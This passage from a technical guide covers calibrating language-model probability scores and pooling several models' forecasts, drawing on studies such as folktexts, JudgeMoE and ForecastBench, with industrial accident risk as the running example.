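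The AUC compares each of the 15 facilities that had an accident with each of the 85 that didn't, which makes 1,275 pairs. The facility with the accident has the higher score in 1,022.5 of them, counting each tie as half, so the AUC is 0.80. The model ranks facilities fairly well, although its scores are much too high.

If the analyst replaces the three scores with 0.02, 0.20 and 0.40, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.106, while the AUC stays at 0.80. The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination, so the analyst can't tell from it alone which of the two is poor.

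Small samples inflate the ECE. If ten facilities share a perfectly calibrated score of 0.3, their observed accident rate will differ from 0.3 by about 0.11 on average. An ECE of 0.1 from 100 facilities spread over ten bins is therefore little evidence of miscalibration.

### The folktexts experiment

In 2024, Cruz and colleagues released folktexts, a software package that turns records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey into prompts. The survey covers about 3.2 million people. In the main task, a model predicts whether a worker earns more than $50,000 a year from ten facts, including age, occupation, education and weekly hours. Predicting income poses the same statistical problem as predicting accidents, because people with the same ten facts earn different amounts.

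Each prompt began by stating that the data described a US resident surveyed in 2018, then listed the facts and asked a multiple-choice question with answers A and B. The score was the rescaled probability of the letter for the higher income, averaged over both orders of the answers. Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models, without giving them any examples, on 160,000 people, 37% of whom earned more than $50,000. For comparison, they trained two conventional statistical models, a logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), on another 1.5 million people.

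These are some of the results, for scores from token probabilities and for probabilities that the models stated:

| Model | Token ECE | Token AUC | Stated ECE | Stated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
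| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.78 |

The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.79 and an ECE of 0.03, and XGBoost had 0.90 and 0.00. Most of the language models ranked people better than the regression, which was trained on 1.5 million examples, but their calibration was far worse. In the most extreme case, Gemma 7B ranked people well but gave nearly everyone a high score, so with a threshold of 0.5 its predictions were correct only 37% of the time.

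Instruction training spread out the scores of Llama 3 70B but did not improve the ranking, since the base and tuned versions had the same AUC. The base model's scores clustered near 0.5, and its confidence was on average 0.07 below its accuracy. After tuning, scores were often near 0 or 1, and confidence was 0.22 above accuracy.

Cruz and colleagues tested whether the scores responded to the strength of the evidence by giving Mixtral 8x7B only a person's birthplace and race, then adding two facts at a time. Birthplace and race reveal little about income, so good scores based on them alone would stay close to the overall rate. Both the base and tuned versions of the model gave less extreme scores when they had fewer facts. But the tuned model's scores varied more, with a standard deviation between 0.16 and 0.41 across the sets of facts, compared with between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model.

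To get stated probabilities, the prompt asked for the chance that the person earned more than $50,000. The software started the answer with "0." and took the most probable digit twice. GPT-4o mini's ECE fell from 0.24 to 0.05 and its Brier score from 0.24 to 0.16. Its AUC fell slightly, perhaps because the models' answers had only a few distinct values, which produced many ties. Calibration improved for most tuned models, but results for base models were mixed.

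GPT-4o mini's ECE of 0.05 didn't carry over to the four other census tasks:

| Task | Token ECE | Stated ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Has a job | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Moved house in the past year | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Commutes for over 20 minutes | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Has public health insurance | 0.33 | 0.10 |

On every task, at least one model gave well-calibrated stated probabilities, but it wasn't always the same model. An analyst therefore can't assume that a model that was well calibrated on incomes will be well calibrated on facilities. How well the models ranked people also varied. On house moves, GPT-4o mini's token scores had an AUC of 0.57, below the logistic regression's 0.61, and its stated probabilities ranked people no better than chance.

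### Calibration within groups

Scores can be calibrated overall but wrong for every group. If half the plants are old, with an accident rate of 15%, and half are new, with a rate of 5%, the overall rate is 10%. Giving every plant a score of 0.10 therefore produces an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though the score is a third too low for old plants and twice the actual rate for new ones.

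Cruz and colleagues checked the income scores by race. The largest differences were in the tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B. Among people with the same true probability of a high income, Black people's scores were lower than Asian people's by an average of 0.17 for Mixtral and 0.13 for Yi. A lender using the same cut-off for everyone would have held Black applicants to a higher standard than Asian applicants. The gaps were smaller in the other models, and GPT-4o mini's gaps shrank when its stated probabilities were used as the scores.

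Base models tended to err in the opposite direction, overestimating Black people's incomes relative to other groups'. Cruz and colleagues suggest that this follows from the narrow spread of base models' scores. If everyone scores about 0.5, the scores are too high for a group with few high earners and too low for a group with many. The gap appeared even though race had the smallest effect of the ten facts on how well the models ranked people. An analyst therefore can't rule out a gap between groups by showing that a sensitive fact has little effect on ranking, and has to draw up a calibration table for each group.

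### Other data and other questions

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) used folktexts on 31 data sets from areas such as medicine, finance and transport. The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.71 for Llama 3.1 8B, but the AUC was above 0.9 on some data sets and no better than chance on others. The median ECE was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

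On many data sets, the scores were too high throughout or too low throughout, even when the ranking was good. This differs from overconfidence, in which scores are too high at the top of the range and too low at the bottom. The scores reflected which facts mattered but not how common the outcome was. This is a serious fault when rating the risk of rare accidents, because a model could rank the most dangerous facilities first and still overstate every risk tenfold.

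Ren and colleagues also had the models predict other columns of the same data sets. For GPT-4o mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between data sets, and the rest was between questions about the same data. So a model's success at predicting fires at chemical plants would be weak evidence that it can predict leaks at the same plants. A model's own estimate of how well it would do was comparatively unreliable. Some measures based on the distribution of its scores were much better guides to its performance, and they don't require known outcomes.

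### Token probabilities against stated ones

In the folktexts results, token probabilities usually ranked people by risk more accurately, while stated probabilities were usually better calibrated, at least for tuned models. Later comparisons have had mixed results.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, from March 2026, compared the two on 490 pairs of chatbot responses, A and B. One score was the token probability of "A". The other was the model's written answer when asked for the probability that A was better. The table shows the average score in each bin and how often A really was better:

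| Range of scores | Token score | A was better | Stated score | A was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.03 | 31% | 0.17 | 12% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.31 | 57% | 0.29 | 41% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 38% | 0.43 | 53% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 36% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.98 | 61% | 0.88 | 76% |

The average gaps in this table are the errors mentioned earlier, 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. Each average gives every bin equal weight, which understates the error of the token probabilities, because most of them fell in the first and last bins, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37. The stated probabilities also had problems, since A was better less often in the 0.6 to 0.8 bin than in the bin below it, although this may be chance in a sample of 490.

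On medical exam questions, token probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence models stated. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US licensing exam and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The models nearly always wrote a number above 80, usually a multiple of five, whether or not they were right. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.51 and 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for the token probability of the chosen letter. Token probabilities also had better Brier scores for all nine models, though the gap for GPT-4o was small (0.09 against 0.10).

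*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests why stated confidence can be so uninformative. Four models answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence. Each model later received its own answer and chose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical stated confidence and 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Adding stated confidence to token probabilities barely improved the prediction of correctness. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a model's readiness to stand by its answer.

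These results may differ because the studies asked models for different things. Bentegeac and colleagues and Kumaran asked models how sure they were of an answer they had just given. Cruz and colleagues and the March 2026 study asked for the probability of an outcome, so the number was itself the answer. This suggests asking "What is the probability of a serious accident within five years?" rather than "How confident are you in your rating?", though the pattern comes from a few studies and is not a tested rule. Dixon found that token probabilities did better even when the stated numbers were probabilities of the possible answers. Token probabilities gave the right label for 88.5% of 200 market commentaries, against 81.5% for the stated numbers, and had a lower Brier score. But each commentary had a hand-checked correct label, so chance played little part in the outcome.

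Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested 20 combinations of five open models and four sets of questions. They kept each model's answer and stated probability fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. The token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.568 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, compared with 0.702 for the stated probabilities. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. This change of text reversed which type of probability scored better in eight of the 20 combinations, whether measured by AUC or by ECE.

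Most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt. The answers were often several tokens long, and without an instruction to be brief, a model can phrase the same answer in many ways, which lowers the probability of each phrasing. A rating from 1 to 5 can be phrased in fewer ways, but the analyst should still read the probabilities under the exact prompt that will produce the published ratings.

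### Why instruction training sharpens the scores

Pretraining penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a base model puts 0.70 on one of two answers in many similar cases, and that answer is right in 60% of them. The model's average loss on these cases is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.60 would reduce the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value.

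*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) builds a theory of calibration on this point. It proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would reduce its loss. It then assumes that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the network to learn, an assumption it only partially proves. If the assumption holds, base models should be calibrated whenever they can predict, before they start writing, how likely they are to give each answer.

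Training by reward lacks this safeguard. It pushes the probability of the more likely answer towards 1, as in the biased coin example, whether that answer is right 60% or 90% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models were not.

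The theory is consistent with the finding in folktexts that base models were badly calibrated on incomes, because it applies only to questions that resemble a reasonable share of the training text. The web is full of trivia questions, but it probably contains few census records rewritten as lists with a choice of A or B, so errors on them would have added very little to a model's pretraining loss. A questionnaire about industrial risk is probably more like the census records than the trivia questions, so an analyst can't count on a base model to be calibrated on it.

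### Reasoning models

Reasoning violates the theory's condition because a model that works out its answer as it writes can't predict that answer at the start. In the tests by Nakkiran and colleagues, even base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering. Reasoning also leaves little spread in the probabilities of the final digit, as the ratings of text showed.

Asking for a stated probability doesn't fully avoid the problem. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) had models answer with different amounts of reasoning and then rate their confidence from 0 to 1. It reports that longer reasoning made them overconfident. The paper suggests using the answer's token probability as a check but leaves testing this to future work. Kumaran's finding about stated confidence also held for four reasoning models.

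A hybrid method reads the token probabilities of the stated number. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the software supplies "0." as the start of the model's confidence and reads the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75:

confidence = sum over digits d of P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05)

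If 7 has a probability of 0.5, 8 has 0.3 and 9 has 0.2, the confidence is 0.82, whereas the printed digit would be 7. Like expected ratings, confidences calculated this way should produce fewer ties than printed digits.

The study also trained models to state better-calibrated confidence. On questions similar to the training questions, the hybrid score's AUC rose from 0.836 to 0.877. On different questions, its Brier score fell from 0.312 to 0.228. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.5 would give a Brier score of 0.25, so on these questions the hybrid score was worse than that baseline before training and only slightly better after it.

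### Recalibration

An analyst who has past cases with known outcomes can use them to correct the scores. Analysts usually split the cases at random, fit a correction to one part and measure the calibration error on the other. Three methods of fitting the correction are common.

**Temperature scaling** divides the log-odds of every score by one number, T:

new log-odds = old log-odds / T

The analyst chooses the T that gives the lowest average log loss on the fitting cases. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. In the comparison of chatbot responses above, token scores of 0.03 and 0.98 corresponded to observed frequencies of 31% and 61%. A T of 6 would change those scores to 0.36 and 0.66, much closer to the observed frequencies. But a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T, so the method can't correct scores that are too high across the whole range.

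**Platt scaling** adds a second number that moves every score in the same direction:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

With a = 0.17 and b = −0.21, the same two scores become 0.31 and 0.61, which match the observed frequencies. Platt scaling suits the data sets on which Ren and colleagues found scores consistently too high or too low, but it assumes that one straight line on the log-odds scale fits the whole range of scores.

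**Isotonic regression** assumes only that the true frequency never falls as the score rises. The analyst sorts the cases by score, merges any group that has a lower observed frequency than the group below it with that lower-scoring group, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall. For the stated probabilities in the same comparison, the frequencies were 12%, 41%, 53%, 46% and 76%. The third and fourth are out of order, so they merge into one group, at about 50% if they are the same size. In the invented table of 100 facilities, isotonic regression would replace scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 with 0.02, 0.20 and 0.40.

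These methods, like quantile matching, cannot improve how a yes-or-no score ranks facilities. Isotonic regression can also lose information because it gives all facilities in a merged group the same score. When the score is an expected rating computed from the probabilities of five digits, temperature scaling changes it by different amounts for different facilities. This can reorder the facilities but doesn't necessarily improve the ranking.

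More flexible calibration methods need more data. As a rough guide, temperature scaling can work with about a hundred labelled cases and Platt scaling with a few hundred, while isotonic regression tends to fit noise with fewer than about a thousand. For rare events, the precision of the estimated rate depends more on the number of accidents than on the number of facilities. If 6 of 200 facilities had an accident, the observed rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4% to 6.5%. With 30 accidents among 1,000 facilities, the range narrows to between 2.1% and 4.3%. No calibration method can set the overall level of the scores more precisely than this from these cases alone.

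Dixon used 240 simulated scenarios to fit a correction similar to Platt scaling, extended to three possible states. Before the correction, the correlation between the spread of a model's answer probabilities and the true uncertainty was about zero. Afterwards it was 0.74. Using more scenarios would have removed little of the remaining error. But Dixon knew the exact probabilities in every scenario, whereas an analyst knows only whether each facility had an accident, which is much less informative.

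### Moving to a new population

A corrected score is calibrated for the population that supplied the cases. Suppose the analyst fits the correction to a sample in which 30% of facilities had an accident, perhaps because someone added extra accidents to have enough to study. The analyst then applies it to a whole industry in which 3% of facilities have one. A facility scores 0.60, and the evidence in its description is as strong a sign of danger as before. Odds, which are p/(1−p), show what the score should become:

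strength of evidence = odds at 0.60 / odds at 0.30 = 1.5 / 0.429 = 3.5

new odds = 3.5 × odds at 0.03 = 3.5 × 0.0309 = 0.108

new probability = 0.108 / 1.108 = 0.098

The calibrated 0.60 becomes about 0.10, so an analyst who kept the old score would overstate the risk sixfold. The change in accident rate lowers the log-odds of every score by 2.63. Anyone who knows the new rate can therefore correct the scores without new labelled cases by adjusting b in Platt scaling, but not by using temperature scaling, which has no additive term.

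The calculation is correct only if the evidence is as strong in the new population as in the old one, and it may not be. Old equipment might be a strong sign of danger in a region with few inspections and a weak one where inspectors order repairs. If the strength were 2 instead of 3.5, the new probability would be about 0.06. Only labelled cases from the new population can reveal such a change. Cruz and colleagues named the population in every prompt because one set of scores can't generally be calibrated for several populations, but naming it doesn't ensure that the model adjusts its scores correctly.

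The analyst calibrates the scores for a particular prompt and model. When Dixon moved the evidence ahead of the definitions in the prompt, without changing either, the estimates for two models moved outside a preset tolerance in 29% and 19% of cases. Rewording the prompt moved them outside that tolerance in 6% and 0% of cases. A new version of the model could shift the scores just as much as these changes, so the analyst should check the calibration again after any change to the prompt or model.

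## How the judgements of several models are averaged

An analyst can combine several models' scores for the same facility, but the result depends on what the analyst averages. Two standard choices are the probabilities and their log-odds. If one model gives "high" a probability of 0.60 and another gives it 0.99, averaging the probabilities gives 0.80, while averaging the log-odds and converting back to a probability gives 0.92. If the analyst first corrects the second model for overconfidence, both averages fall to about 0.68.

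### What the analyst can average

Raw logits are the worst quantity to average. Only the differences between a model's logits affect its probabilities, so each model's zero point is arbitrary. Suppose the token "5" has a logit of 12 in model A and 25 in model B. Adding 10 to all of B's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged but raise the average for "5" from 18.5 to 23.5. The scale of the logits can also differ between models. A gap of 2 between the logits of "4" and "3" makes "4" about seven times as probable in any model, but a tuned model may produce that gap on weak evidence and a base model only on strong evidence.

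Averaging the logits of all five digits and then applying the softmax removes the arbitrary zeros but not the difference in scale. It also requires one matching token per digit in both vocabularies. It is easier to calculate each model's answer distribution first and combine those. Here are two models' distributions for the example facility, with the two usual ways of combining them:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Expected rating |
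|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.050 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 2.65 |
| Model B | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.140 | 3.91 |
| Linear pool | 0.030 | 0.275 | 0.175 | 0.425 | 0.095 | 3.28 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.030 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.434 | 0.112 | 3.39 |

The models would print a 2 and a 4, which average to 3. A assigns that rating a probability of only 0.25, and B only 0.10.

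The average of the two expected ratings is 3.28, the same as the expected rating of the linear pool. These values always match because an expected rating is a weighted sum of probabilities, so the analyst can average before or after summing. Averaging the expected ratings doesn't work for the logarithmic pool, which multiplies probabilities. An analyst who keeps only the expected ratings also can't recover the linear pool's probability of a 4 or more, which is 0.52.

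*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) calls a related property of the linear pool eventwise independence, meaning that the pooled probability of an outcome depends only on the probabilities the forecasters gave that outcome. The analyst therefore gets 0.52 whether she reduces the scale to two categories, "3 or less" and "4 or more", before or after pooling. With the logarithmic pool, she gets 0.53 if she reduces it before pooling and 0.55 if she reduces it afterwards.

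### The two pools

The linear pool is an arithmetic mean of probabilities. The logarithmic pool is a geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one. With weights w that also sum to one:

linear pool: P(k) = w(A) × P_A(k) + w(B) × P_B(k)

logarithmic pool: P(k) = c × P_A(k)^w(A) × P_B(k)^w(B)

Here c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With only two answers, the logarithmic pool is the same as averaging the models' log-odds and converting the result back to a probability.

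Take the models that give "high" 0.60 and 0.99. The linear pool is 0.795. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 4.60, which average 2.50, and this corresponds to 0.924. B contributes over nine-tenths of the total log-odds, so it nearly decides the result alone. Now suppose that past cases show B to be overconfident and that temperature scaling divides its log-odds by 4:

| | Model A | Model B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
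|---|---|---|---|---|
| B as reported | 0.60 | 0.990 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| B corrected | 0.60 | 0.759 | 0.680 | 0.685 |

The two pools differ by 0.129 before the correction and by 0.005 after it, and both corrected results are well below either of the earlier ones. Correcting B matters more here than the choice of pool. In general, the pools give similar results when the models' probabilities are moderate and similar, and very different results when one model's probabilities are much closer to 0 or 1 than the other's.

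Each pool has a theoretical justification. Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, looks for the distribution with the smallest average distance from those of the individual forecasters. This is the linear pool if the Brier score defines the distance. With the logarithmic score, it is either the logarithmic or the linear pool, depending on the direction in which the distance is measured.

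Krüger also shows that the linear pool's Brier score is lower than the average of its members' scores by an amount that depends only on how much they disagree. For the uncorrected models above, this gain is (0.39/2)² = 0.038, whether or not the facility is high-risk. If it is, the models' squared errors are 0.160 and 0.0001, which average 0.080, and the pool's is 0.042. If it isn't, the average is 0.670 and the pool's error is 0.632. The better model can still have a smaller error than the pool.

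### Why averages can be underconfident

Suppose half the facilities in a group will have an accident, and each of two models uses a different warning sign. Each sign is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. When its sign is present, a model outputs 0.80, which is perfectly calibrated. If both models output 0.80, either pool also returns 0.80.

The correct answer is 0.94. The odds start at 1 to 1, and each of the two signs multiplies them by 4, which makes them 16 to 1. Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100 such facilities, both signs appear at 34, of which 32 will have an accident.

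Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) showed that linear pools (weighted averages) of calibrated forecasts are underconfident in general. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues explain why in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2019). Each forecast combines the prior (the probability before any evidence) with the forecaster's own evidence, so averaging two forecasts counts the prior twice and pulls the result too far towards it. Krüger finds that the size of the error depends on how much the forecasters disagree. If they never disagreed, they would in effect have the same evidence, and their average would be right.

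Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled forecast away from the prior:

new log-odds = prior log-odds + g × (pooled log-odds − prior log-odds)

A prior of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so a g of 2 doubles the log-odds of the averaged forecast and turns 0.80 into 0.94. Neyman reports that Satopää and colleagues found a factor of about 2 to work well on real forecasts, and describes an extremised logarithmic pool as a state-of-the-art method.

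### When extremising backfires

Whether to extremise depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Neyman imagines two experts predicting the next toss of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen one toss come up heads, so each gives heads a probability of 2/3. If they saw different tosses, the combined probability should be 3/4, but if they saw the same toss, it should stay at 2/3 and extremising would make it less accurate.

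Sometimes the average is already too extreme. In an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts who know nothing in advance about the default rate estimate the chance that a borrower will default. Each sees the records of two past borrowers, and one of these borrowers is the same for both experts. The first expert saw two defaults and estimates 0.75. The second saw one default and estimates 0.50. The average is 0.625. But both of the first expert's borrowers defaulted, including the shared one, so the second expert's other borrower must have repaid. Two of the three borrowers therefore defaulted, which gives an estimate of 0.60. The average is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

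Two models that read the same description of a facility share most of their evidence, so an analyst has little reason to double their log-odds unless past cases support it.

Extremising away from the wrong starting point can do even more damage. Lichtendahl and colleagues point out that many published methods push forecasts away from 0.5 whatever the base rate. Suppose 3% of facilities have an accident and two models with independent evidence both report 0.10. Both have found signs of danger, so the combined probability should be above 0.10. Doubling the log-odds relative to 0.5 gives 0.012, which is less than the base rate. Starting from 3% instead gives:

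combined odds = (0.111 × 0.111) / 0.031 = 0.40

This is a probability of about 0.29. For rare accidents, the choice of starting point can thus change the answer more than twentyfold.

Overconfidence is another reason for caution, because extremising pushes both models' log-odds further from zero even if training has already pushed them too far. Overconfidence can also cancel the underconfidence that comes from averaging independent evidence. If each of the models with independent warning signs doubles its log-odds, it reports 0.94 instead of 0.80. A plain logarithmic pool then returns 0.94, which is correct, because averaging halves the combined log-odds that the models had doubled.

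### Matching the rule to the situation

The last example comes from Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*. They worked out when each of a dozen or so rules gives the correct probability, and checked the results by simulation. These are some of their rules for two reports of 0.30 and 0.80:

| Situation | Correct rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The question has two equally likely meanings, and each report answers one | Linear pool | 0.55 |
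| The evidence is independent, but both models double their log-odds | Logarithmic pool | 0.57 |
| The evidence is independent and the models are calibrated | Multiply the odds | 0.63 |
| The reports concern two events, one of which includes the other, and the question is whether either happens | Take the larger | 0.80 |
| The reports concern two independent events, and the question is whether either happens | 1 − 0.70 × 0.20 | 0.86 |

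The second and third rows assume a prior of 0.5. The linear pool would be right if the analyst had not said whether the facility included the warehouse next door, and only one of the models had counted it. The last row would apply if one model had estimated the chance of a fire and the other the chance of an unrelated leak. Averaging the two would understate the chance that at least one of these happens.

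Tammet and colleagues also measured what the wrong rule costs. The table shows the extra log loss per case, in bits, compared with using the true probability:

| Situation | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible meanings | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, calibrated models | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Independent evidence, doubled log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

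The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three rules in these simulations. That is some reason to use it when the analyst doesn't know which situation applies, but the simulations cover only two sources and yes-or-no questions.

When models share part of their evidence, no single amount of extremising is right for every case. In a simulation where each source had one shared and one private observation, the best fixed amount still lost 0.044 bits per case. Differences in sharpness between models are easier to correct. When one source doubled its log-odds and the other halved them, weights of 1/2 and 2 removed the loss entirely, while the best equal weights lost about 0.10 bits.

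An analyst can't choose between these rules by counting correct yes-or-no answers at a threshold of 0.5. Tammet and colleagues prove that both pools and the probability from the multiplied odds exceed 0.5 in exactly the same cases, when the two models' probabilities add up to more than 1. The choice matters at other thresholds. If two models give probabilities of 0.02 and 0.09, the linear pool is 0.055 and the logarithmic pool is 0.043, so only the linear pool exceeds a 5% threshold for sending an inspector.

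### A near-zero from one model

A logarithmic pool gives great influence to any model that assigns an answer a very low probability. Neyman presents this as an advantage, with an example in which a monster is hiding under one of three beds. Two experts have each checked a different bed and found nothing. Each gives the bed they checked a probability of 0.04% and splits the rest equally between the other two. The linear pool gives the third bed only 50%, but the logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is much more sensible.

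The logarithmic pool's advantage depends on the more confident model having evidence for its confidence. Suppose model A gives an accident at a facility a probability of 0.30, and model B, which instruction training has made overconfident, gives it 0.00001. The linear pool is 0.15 and the logarithmic pool is 0.002. B's near-zero probability lowers the logarithmic pool so much that the facility A flagged is missed, even though B may have no information that A lacks.

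If any model's probability is exactly zero, the logarithmic pool is zero too, whatever the other models' probabilities. This can happen by accident when a service returns only the most probable tokens and the analyst records the missing ones as zeros. Analysts usually fix this by setting a floor, a minimum probability for every model, but the result then depends largely on the floor they choose. For example, raising B's probability to 0.001 makes the pool 0.02, ten times as high as before. For a rating meant to identify dangerous facilities, the linear pool is safer unless the analyst has checked that each model's small probabilities are accurate.

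### JudgeMoE

In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested pooling the answer distributions of models that grade text. They used six small open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models scored summaries, conversations, explanations and translations, and the researchers measured success by rank correlation with human scores. The main test covered ten combinations of data set and scoring scale (1 to 5 or 1 to 10).

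For each text, a small trained network reads the six distributions and gives each model a weight. The system then takes a weighted logarithmic pool, sharpens it slightly and calculates the expected score. It adds a small constant to every probability to prevent vetoes. These are the average correlations:

| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool with equal weights | 0.304 |
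| Logarithmic pool with fixed weights based on past errors | 0.341 |
| Best single model for each combination | 0.341 |
| JudgeMoE | 0.383 |

The pool with equal weights did worse than the best single model, so adding models can make a rating less accurate. JudgeMoE's gain over equal weights was statistically clear, but the confidence intervals for its gains over the other two methods just included zero. When Liu and colleagues added six more combinations without changing the system, JudgeMoE's average lead over the best single model was 0.039, and it won in 12 of the 16 combinations. Its lead over fixed weights shrank to 0.025 and remained uncertain. The comparison with the best single model is demanding because the strongest model is chosen separately for each combination.

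The study also shows how much information is lost by averaging printed scores. A version of JudgeMoE that received only each model's printed score had a correlation of 0.263. With both printed and expected scores, it reached 0.367, close to the full system's 0.383. An analyst who can get only expected scores from some models therefore loses much less than one who has only printed scores.

JudgeMoE's worst failures came from combining mismatched models. On translations scored from 1 to 5, its correlation was 0.038. Tests on validation data showed that Qwen2.5-7B was making the results worse. Keeping only the best two models and retraining raised the correlation to 0.165, compared with 0.141 for the best single model. Adding a strong model could also lower the correlation. COMET, a specialised program for grading translations, had a correlation of 0.433 by itself on the 1–10 scale, but adding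 it to a pool of three language models reduced JudgeMoE's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162.

### Pairs of weaker forecasters

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two weaker models can together match a stronger one. It uses real events, which are closer to accidents than human scores of text are. The data come from ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which models give probabilities for yes-or-no questions about the future whose answers later become known.

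They sorted 70 forecasters into 16 overlapping groups, each with more than 1,000 questions that every member had answered. In each group they set aside the model with the best Brier score and combined the others in pairs, 1,121 pairs in all. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The weights could not be negative but didn't have to sum to one, so they could also raise or lower the forecasts as a whole.

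| Method | Groups where some pair matched or beat the best model | Pairs that did so | Pairs that matched or beat both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 11 of 16 | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 8 of 16 | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Mean of log-odds | 8 of 16 | 4.6% | 61.5% |

The figure of 11 groups out of 16 overstates the odds of success because it uses each group's best pair on the test questions, which an analyst choosing in advance wouldn't know. The share of all pairs that succeeded, 28%, is a better guide. The last column is the most useful in practice. A learned pool was almost always at least as good as both its members, while a simple mean was worse than the better member about a third of the time.

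Learning the weights made more difference than choosing between probabilities and log-odds. Adding more models helped little. The number of groups in which the learned linear pool succeeded rose to 12 with three forecasters and fell back to 11 with four or five. The gains were more widespread for finance questions than for politics questions. Peng and colleagues suggest this is partly because the best models were much less accurate on finance (Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.25, against 0.08 to 0.11 on politics), which left more room for improvement.

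The results may not apply to very rare events. In this study, if one forecast was exactly 0 and none was 1, every rule returned 0, even the linear pool. Accidents at facilities would also provide far fewer positive cases from which to learn the weights.

### Choosing weights

If the analyst knows how large each model's errors are and how they vary together, there is a formula for the best weights. For two unbiased models with error variances v(A) and v(B) and covariance c:

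weight of A = (v(B) − c) / (v(A) + v(B) − 2c)

Suppose the variance of the errors is 1 for A and 4 for B. If the errors are uncorrelated, the best weights are 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. If their covariance is 1.6 (a correlation of 0.8), the best weights are 1.33 for A and −0.33 for B. The best weights are very sensitive to the covariance, which the analyst has to estimate from limited data.

This sensitivity helps to explain the "forecast combination puzzle". *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed over 50 years of research and found that equal weights are hard to beat, even though more sophisticated weights should do better in theory. Equal weights don't have to be estimated. Alternatively, a median, or a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest forecasts, limits the effect of one extreme forecast. The two recent studies of language models found more benefit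 from learned weights, but they had hundreds or thousands of labelled cases.

Labelled cases can also make weak models worth keeping. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, combined models that pick the better of two responses. In the simplest version of the theory, each model's vote is weighted by the log-odds of its accuracy. The weight is 2.20 for a model that is right 90% of the time, 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time, so that last model's votes count towards the other response. On RewardBench 2, a set of 1,865 comparisons, recalibrated predictions from all 174 models had a log loss of 0.006, against 0.013 for the five most accurate models. The full panel also beat the top five on three other sets, by smaller margins.

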